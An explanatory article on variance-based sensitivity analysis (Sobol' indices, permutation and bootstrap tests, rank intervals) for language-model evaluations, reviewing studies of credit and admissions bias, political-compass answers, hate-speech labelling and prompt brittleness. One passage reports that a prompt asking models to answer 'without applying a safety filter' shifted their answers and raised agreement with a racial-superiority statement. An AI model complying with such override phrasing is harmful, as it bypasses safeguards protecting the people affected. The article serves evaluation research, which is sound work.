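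A dummy feature is a simpler check. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) use a dummy input to measure approximation error in *sensobol*, an R package for pick-freeze designs. An input counts as influential only if its whole interval is above the dummy's. For existing records, a shuffled copy of the real feature makes a good dummy because it has the same values in the same proportions. But a single dummy's index can be unusually high or low, and the permutation test in effect uses 999 dummies.

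Dummy inputs are especially useful for statistics that are not zero when an input has no effect. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) studies a measure that lays a grid over a scatterplot of the output against an input and counts the empty cells. Even for a useless input, about 37% of the cells are empty, or 5% after a correction that fills in isolated gaps. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, almost every useless input would therefore be classified as influential.

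A feature that can't be told apart from a dummy may still have an effect. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) examines PAWN, a measure based on the whole output distribution. For one test function, the estimates were so unstable that ten inputs with real effects were indistinguishable from a dummy.

### Resampling whole families of prompts

Once a feature has passed these tests, a bootstrap interval shows how precise the estimate of its index is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. Prompts built from one request should not be treated as independent either, so the bootstrap should draw whole families of these prompts with replacement and keep every prompt in each family. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes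 a hierarchical version, which resamples prompts within the chosen families as well and gives more cautious intervals.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a standard formula for the cost of such grouping:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same family. With 200 families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 2,000 prompts tell the team as much about the average score as 540 independent ones. The loss is similar for a feature that is constant within each family. A feature that varies within families can even gain precision, because comparisons between related prompts cancel much of the variation that they share.

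The difference is sometimes small in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the quality of their research proposals, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11–27%, but all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking.

Small numbers of families are a bigger problem. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8–12% of the time. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has only 20 items, each with 84 answers. For one effect on harmful answers, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gives 0.18. Some resamples contained almost no variation in harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper treats the 0.025 as its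 main result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. That gives some support for the direction of the effect, but with 20 items, 0.025 is probably too low.

Bootstrapping an index introduces another bias. A resampled dataset contains duplicate records, which share both a feature value and an output, so outputs within a bin look more alike than they are. The bootstrap values of the corrected estimate, ε², therefore centre on the uncorrected η². For 50 templates that have no effect in 200 prompts, they would centre on about 0.25, and the interval could exclude the true index of zero. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the original η² from each bootstrap ε², then subtracting those differences from the original ε². Even then, the bootstrap is unreliable when the true index is close to zero, and the permutation test is the better choice.

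### Narrow intervals in the wrong place

Partition bias can also make an interval exclude the true value, and more data makes this worse by narrowing the interval around the biased estimate. With four left-closed equiprobable bins, the estimate for X1 in the three-feature example converges to 0.264 instead of 0.558. A 95% interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.31 with 1,000 records, and from 0.259 to 0.269 with 100,000.

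The interval is correct for the index of the binned feature, but not for that of the original feature, because the bias from fixed bins doesn't shrink as N grows. For the rank estimator, Chhaibi and colleagues state that the interval is valid for the index itself only if the bias term in their theorem shrinks faster than 1/√N.

### How much data the order of two features needs

Suppose two independent yes/no features each occur in half of the prompts. Their true indices are 0.10 and 0.08, their effects are additive, and the rest of the variation is normally distributed. A team with 1,000 independent records can be almost certain that both features matter, but much less certain which matters more.

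Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare the features, because the two estimates come from the same records and their errors may be correlated. The analyst should compute an interval for the difference instead, either by bootstrapping it or by using a large-sample formula. In a large sample, the error of an index is close to the average of one contribution from each record:

c_i = [(1 − S_i)(y − ȳ)² − (y − ȳ_i)²] / Var(Y)

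Here y is the record's output, ȳ is the overall average and ȳ_i is the average for the record's value of feature i. The standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of c_A − c_B across records, divided by √N. In this example it is approximately

2 × √[(S_A + S_B)(1 − S_A − S_B) / N]

With 1,000 records, this gives 0.024, which is larger than the true difference of 0.02. The estimates would come out in the wrong order about one time in five. The table shows how many records the team would need for an 80% chance of reaching each conclusion:

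| Conclusion | Records needed |
|---|---|
| The weaker feature has an effect | 90 |
| The stronger feature ranks above the weaker one | 11,600 |
| The same, corrected for all 66 pairs among twelve features | 26,000 |

The first two rows use a 5% test, and the third divides the 5% by 66. Establishing the order takes well over a hundred times as much data as establishing that the weaker feature matters. If the weaker index were 0.06 instead of 0.08, about 2,600 records would be enough for the second row. If the features were constant within families and the design effect were 3.7, the 11,600 records would rise to about 43,000.

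### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, use such pairwise comparisons to compute an interval for each feature's rank. They use SHAP values, which divide each of a model's predictions among its features. When they drew samples of 50 records from a bike-sharing dataset, 69.4% of the samples gave one order of the features, and 29.1% gave the same order with month and working day swapped.

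Their method tests every pair of features and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important. If two of twelve features are significantly more important than a given feature and seven are significantly less important, its rank is between 3 and 5. The method assumes that importance scores are averages over records, but analysts can use the contributions c_i to apply it to Sobol' indices in large samples.

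Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrapping the ranks directly and reporting the middle 95% often misses the true ranks. The bootstrap treats the observed gaps between features as real, but gaps between nearly tied features are mostly noise. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) finds a similar weakness in an earlier simulation-based method, whose intervals can cover the true ranks far less often than they should.

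The pairwise method has the opposite fault, producing intervals that are wider than necessary. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, its intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) avoids much of this excess caution by checking only the top of the list. Its procedure tests whether the first feature really exceeds all the others, then whether the second exceeds all those below it, and stops at the first failure. The procedure accounts for the winner having been selected from the data, and it needs no correction for the number of pairs.

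Goldwasser and Hooker assume that the scores are independent, although their procedure also worked when the scores were mildly correlated. Indices for word count and character count would be strongly correlated if estimated from the same prompts. For features like these, the pairwise method is safer because it uses the difference within each record. With 1,000 records, it would usually leave the features with indices of 0.10 and 0.08 tied, even if they were the only two in the ranking.

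## What studies of language models have found

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, computed first-order indices for language models that judge loan and university applicants. These judgments are relevant to safety because a biased model could deny someone a loan or a university place. The models are from 2024 and are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

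### Loans and university places

The credit task uses 1,000 profiles of German bank customers from a public dataset. Each prompt lists about twenty facts about a customer and asks whether the credit risk is "Good" or "Bad". The output is the probability of "Bad" divided by the combined probability of the two words. Cyberey and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the model, so the scores contain no sampling noise. Most of the features are discrete, such as checking account status (four values), credit history (five) and loan purpose (eleven). Age, loan amount and loan duration are numeric.

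In the admissions task, the prompt gives a grade average, the number of campus activities, the number of strong recommendation letters and one of 17 universities. The output is the probability of "Yes", again divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

These are the five largest first-order indices for each model in the credit task, when the prompt contains no information about gender:

| Model | Five largest indices | Sum |
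|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Credit history 0.33, employment duration 0.28, checking account 0.18, savings 0.16, instalment rate 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Ministral-8B | Credit history 0.36, employment duration 0.32, checking account 0.23, instalment rate 0.12, savings 0.09 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Employment duration 0.38, credit history 0.24, checking account 0.15, age 0.10, savings 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 | Credit history 0.66, employment duration 0.18, checking account 0.14, job 0.10, instalment rate 0.07 | 1.15 |

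The same three features rank highest for every model. Fin-Llama3, which had extra training on financial text, relies on credit history far more than the other models do.

The admissions indices are less evenly spread:

| Feature | Number of values | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 7 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Recommendation letters | 4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
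| Campus activities | 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| University | 17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

### Why the indices were computed

Ranking features was not the purpose of the study. Cyberey and colleagues wanted to test a new way of auditing models for gender and racial bias, called activation steering, which changes a concept inside the model instead of in the prompt. For gender, it works roughly as follows:

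1. Run the model on sentences that range from stereotypically male to stereotypically female, and find the direction in its internal activations that tracks the difference.
2. For each loan application, remove whatever the activations already contain along that direction.
3. Add the direction back at a chosen strength, from −1 (male) to 1 (female) in steps of 0.2.
4. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope measures how much the decision depends on gender.

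Steering might also disturb other things, such as how the model processes a credit history. The Sobol' indices can check for this, because the shares of the other features should stay about the same if steering changes only gender.

In the credit task, the top five features kept the same order in every model. Steering changed none of their indices by more than 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender in the prompt changed them by up to 0.02, and adding a male or female first name by up to 0.07. That largest change was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the index of the checking account rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

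The admissions results are less favourable to steering. For Ministral-8B, steering lowered the index of the grade average from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59, while adding names lowered it only to 0.60. Cyberey and colleagues describe the admissions results as similar to the credit results, which overstates the similarity.

Stable indices are also weaker evidence than they look. An index is a ratio of variances, so it wouldn't change if steering halved every feature's effect on the decision. In the credit task, the steered figures are averages over six steering strengths from 0 to 1, so a rise at one strength could cancel a fall at another. Reporting the variance of the output at each strength, alongside the indices, would deal with both problems.

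### Credit indices that sum to more than 1

The five largest indices sum to more than 1 for three of the four models, which is impossible for exact indices of independent features. Rounding could add at most 0.025 to each sum, and including the features outside the top five can only increase the totals.

Cyberey and colleagues mention the most likely cause in a footnote. Some features of the bank's customers are correlated, such as job with employment duration and age with housing, so their first-order indices partly count the same variance. In a model with no interactions, an average correlation of only about 0.05 between the effects of the five features would be enough to produce a sum of 1.15.

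Small-sample bias explains little of the excess over 1. With one bin per value and 1,000 profiles, the plug-in estimator would add only about 0.014 to the sum for Llama-3.1-8B. Chance matters more, because features that are independent among bank customers in general would still be slightly correlated in a sample of 1,000. If the model just added up their effects, the sum would vary around 1 with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the 1.05 for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. The 1.12 and 1.15 are roughly three and four standard errors above 1, so they probably reflect real correlation between the features.

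The indices for Qwen2.5-7B, which sum to 0.94, are no more trustworthy as separate shares than those for the other three models. All four models judged the same customers, so the features are equally correlated. Correlation can raise the sum while interactions lower it, so a sum near 1 may only mean that the two effects roughly cancel.

Cyberey and colleagues define S_i and cite a 2010 article by Saltelli and colleagues about pick-freeze designs, but they don't name their estimator. A pick-freeze design needs profiles that combine the features freely, and according to the footnote, the dataset lacks some combinations. It seems more likely that they estimated the indices from the 1,000 existing profiles.

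Loan amounts in German marks seldom repeat exactly, so grouping them by exact value and using the plug-in formula would have given the loan amount an index close to 1. It isn't in the top five for any model, so the analysis must have grouped the amounts into ranges or treated them in some other way.

The index for age could still be inflated. If customers' ages take about 50 different values and each has its own bin, small-sample bias would add between 0.04 and 0.05, nearly half of the 0.10 reported for age in Qwen2.5-7B. The bias for savings, which has five values, would be less than 0.004. Without the bias, age would rank below savings.

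### Admissions indices that sum to much less than 1

In the admissions task, the four indices leave between 28% and 49% of the variance unexplained. Interactions between features are the obvious explanation, because the output contains no sampling noise and the features need not be correlated, since the researchers could choose the applicants' grades and letters freely.

The task also makes interactions likely. According to the prompt, the university accepts only 10% of applicants, and a probability can't fall below zero. A weak applicant's probability is therefore close to zero however many letters they have, while a strong applicant may gain a lot from one more. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.4 to applicants with both high grades and several letters, and 0 to everyone else, and each attribute occurred independently in half of the applicants. Grades and letters would each have a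 first-order index of one third, and their interaction would account for the remaining third of the variance.

If interactions explain the gap, the low first-order indices of the other features are only weak evidence that those features don't matter. University has a first-order index of 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B, but its total-effect index could be from 0.01 to 0.50. For recommendation letters, the upper limit is 0.56.

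Partition bias is the other possible explanation, since the estimator is unknown. The grade average takes seven values, from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Suppose these values are equally common, only a 4.0 gives an applicant a real chance, and the software puts 3.5 and 4.0 in the same bin. The estimated index would then be 42% of the true one. The risk is greater for the 17 universities because they have no natural order.

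A complete grid of the four features would need only 7 × 6 × 4 × 17 = 2,856 prompts, one per combination, and would give every first-order and total-effect index exactly. Cyberey and colleagues report only first-order indices.

### Discrimination can have a very small index

The study gives Sobol' indices for the other features but not for gender or race. An index for either would probably be small even where the bias is serious.

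When the prompt stated the gender, Llama-3.1-8B rated men 0.69 percentage points more likely than women to have bad credit. Steering gave a difference of about 5 points. If half of the applicants are women and the model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 5-point gap contributes 0.25 × 5² = 6.25 to a variance of 400, which gives gender an index of 0.016. The smaller gap gives an index of 0.0003. A bank could face legal trouble over a 5-point gap between otherwise identical men and women, yet gender would rank near the bottom of a list of twenty features ordered by index, so the difference between the conditional means is the number to report for protected attributes.

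The result also depends heavily on how the prompt conveys the attribute. In another of the study's tasks, the model decides whether to convict a defendant from a single quoted utterance. Cyberey and colleagues conveyed race either through the dialect of the utterance or through an explicit label such as "a black man". With dialect, Llama-3.1-8B convicted Black defendants 1.41 percentage points less often than white ones. With the label, the gap was 14.44 points. The contribution to the variance grows with the square of the gap, so race would contribute about 100 times as much with the label as with dialect.

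For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, even the direction of the effect depended on how race was signalled. The model convicted speakers of African American English 2.91 points more often, but defendants labelled as Black 14.70 points less often. One explanation is that models have learned to react to explicit mentions of race and not to dialect, though the experiment can't confirm it. Researchers who report an index for "race" need to specify which version of the feature it describes.

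### Political answers

Other studies split the variance of language-model outputs without calling the results Sobol' indices. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores a respondent from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis. The study tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

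The prompts varied in language (14 options), introductory text, wording and order of the instructions, format of the answer keys, order of the options and wording of the assigned political persona. These choices allow 134,400 combinations. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 of them for each model, persona and level of numerical precision, using a Latin hypercube so that every option appeared about as often as intended. They used analysis of variance to estimate the effects of these six prompt features and of numerical precision.

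Language was among the most influential factors, often shifting a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction wording and answer format also mattered, while numerical precision had little effect on the larger models. With 5,400 configurations per model, nearly every factor was statistically significant, so Debevc and colleagues focus on the size of the effects.

They report standard deviations in points instead of shares of variance. To convert one into a share, an analyst would square it and divide by the total variance, which makes the differences between factors look larger. A factor with a standard deviation of 0.8 explains about two and a half times as much variance as one with 0.5. However, points show how large the effects are, while shares always add up to 100%, even when the total variance is tiny. The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre of the compass whatever its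 persona, and its answers to individual items agreed with the expected direction 50% of the time, which is chance level. A table of shares would make its "political bias" look as substantial as that of any other model.

The effects are close to first-order indices, but Debevc and colleagues fit a separate analysis for each persona, so that a language's effects don't cancel out when it pushes two personas in opposite directions. Averaging the variances over the personas then gives the effect of language alone plus its interaction with persona. This is a sensible choice, but it makes the figures somewhat larger than first-order effects would be.

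The analysis leaves some residual variance, which it treats as unexplained. The main experiment computes the expected position from the probabilities of the four answers, read directly from the model, so running the same prompt again would give the same number. The residual must therefore come mostly from interactions among the prompt factors, plus a little from the uneven sampling of combinations. Finding out which interactions matter would require more runs, because 300 configurations are too few to estimate them all.

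The share of variance due to the prompt also depends on temperature. For the four largest models, Debevc and colleagues recalculated the results at temperatures from 0 to 2. The combined noise stayed roughly constant, but at low temperatures more of it came from differences between prompts and less from uncertainty within each answer. If a model is split 51% to 49% between two answers, it always picks the first at temperature 0, but a trivial change to the prompt can flip the choice. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise may therefore raise the indices of the prompt features.

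Letting a model reason before it answers can make its answers vary less between prompts. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen models' social positions varied less in all 24 comparisons. The median standard deviation was 56% of its value without reasoning, so the corresponding variance was less than a third as large. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not account for the whole reduction.

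One of the introductory texts, which asks the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", is more relevant to safety than the political scores. When the models wrote out their answers before choosing an option, this text moved their social positions by 0.59 to 3.12 points. It also raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. An index for "introductory text" would average this instruction with several harmless disclaimers. If the instruction appeared in a tenth of the prompts and shifted the score by 3.12 points, it would add 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.12² = 0.88 to the variance, more than the effect of language.

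### Hate speech

Debevc and colleagues also had the same models classify 13,320 English texts as hate speech or not. Content moderation depends on such judgements, so these classifications are relevant to safety.

Political personas had much less effect on "hate" labels than on the questionnaire. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model moved from −2.73 to 6.94 on the questionnaire's economic axis when told to support free markets, and to −7.42 when told to be a Marxist. But across all the models, the average probability of a "hate" label varied between personas with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. A feature can dominate one output and barely affect another, even in the same model, so a ranking of features for political answers shouldn't be reused for moderation.

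The standard deviation attributed to instruction wording was 0.22 for the smallest Gemma model and between 0.06 and 0.10 for all the others. Uncertainty about individual texts was the largest component, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.37. For the smallest Gemma model it was 0.33, so even there instruction wording contributed less than half as much variance. For the largest Gemma model, instruction wording contributed at most a quarter as much.

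The small persona effect could hide bias between target groups, because Debevc and colleagues averaged the probability over all the texts before splitting its variance. If a persona made the model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the two changes could cancel out. A moderation team would worry about this kind of bias, and a separate analysis for each target group would reveal it.

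Without any persona, the models recognised hate speech against some groups better than others, which gives reason to expect differences between groups. Debevc and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over the models, it was 0.69 for LGBTQ+ targets and 0.57 for women.

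### Questions and the way they are worded

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's success on a benchmark depends on the questions and how much on their wording. The researchers took six multiple-choice benchmarks and made 15 altered versions of each question without changing the correct answer, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or a persona, or by paraphrasing. The output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it measures capability, not safety. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, comes closest to a safety benchmark.

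The calculation starts from a table of results with one row per question and one column per version of the question. By the law of total variance, the variance of the results is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the row averages, which measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second is the average variance within rows, which measures how much the result for a single question changes with its wording. Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total the brittleness score. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

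The brittleness score is the same quantity as the total-effect index of wording. Romanou and colleagues could estimate it fairly easily because each question appears in every version, so every row is a group of exact matches.

The first-order index of wording is about 0.002, less than a hundredth of its total effect, which is above 0.25. Claude's average accuracy ranged from 72% with extra spaces between words to 80% with spaces around the prompt. The variance of the 16 averages, including the one for the original version, is about 0.0004, and the variance of a 0/1 score with a mean of 0.77 is about 0.18. The first-order index is the ratio of these two variances. A change in wording makes some questions harder and others easier, and most of these effects cancel in the average.

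Some of the total effect may be sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues' full decomposition has three parts (question, wording and repeated run), but they ran each version only once, so they describe the brittleness score as an upper bound on the effect of wording, particularly for the commercial models.

The brittleness score also varied between benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these tests, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for GPQA. A model with no competence that guesses afresh among four options each time the wording changes would get about a quarter of the versions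 of each question right. All the questions would then have about the same average score, and nearly all the variance would be between versions of the same question, so the brittleness score would be close to 1.

A similar table could be used to measure how much wording affects harm. Its rows would be harmful requests, its columns different wordings of each request, and its entries harm scores averaged over several runs. The variance within the rows, after removing the remaining noise, would give the total effect of wording. A team that already had such records would need no new runs. Cyberey and colleagues, Debevc and colleagues, and Romanou and colleagues report no total-effect index for a safety output.

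Such a table still couldn't show how edits combine, because it would treat each wording as a whole. In a separate test, Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in sequence to MMLU questions and gave the edited questions to Qwen3-8B. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit did, and the result depended on the order of the edits.
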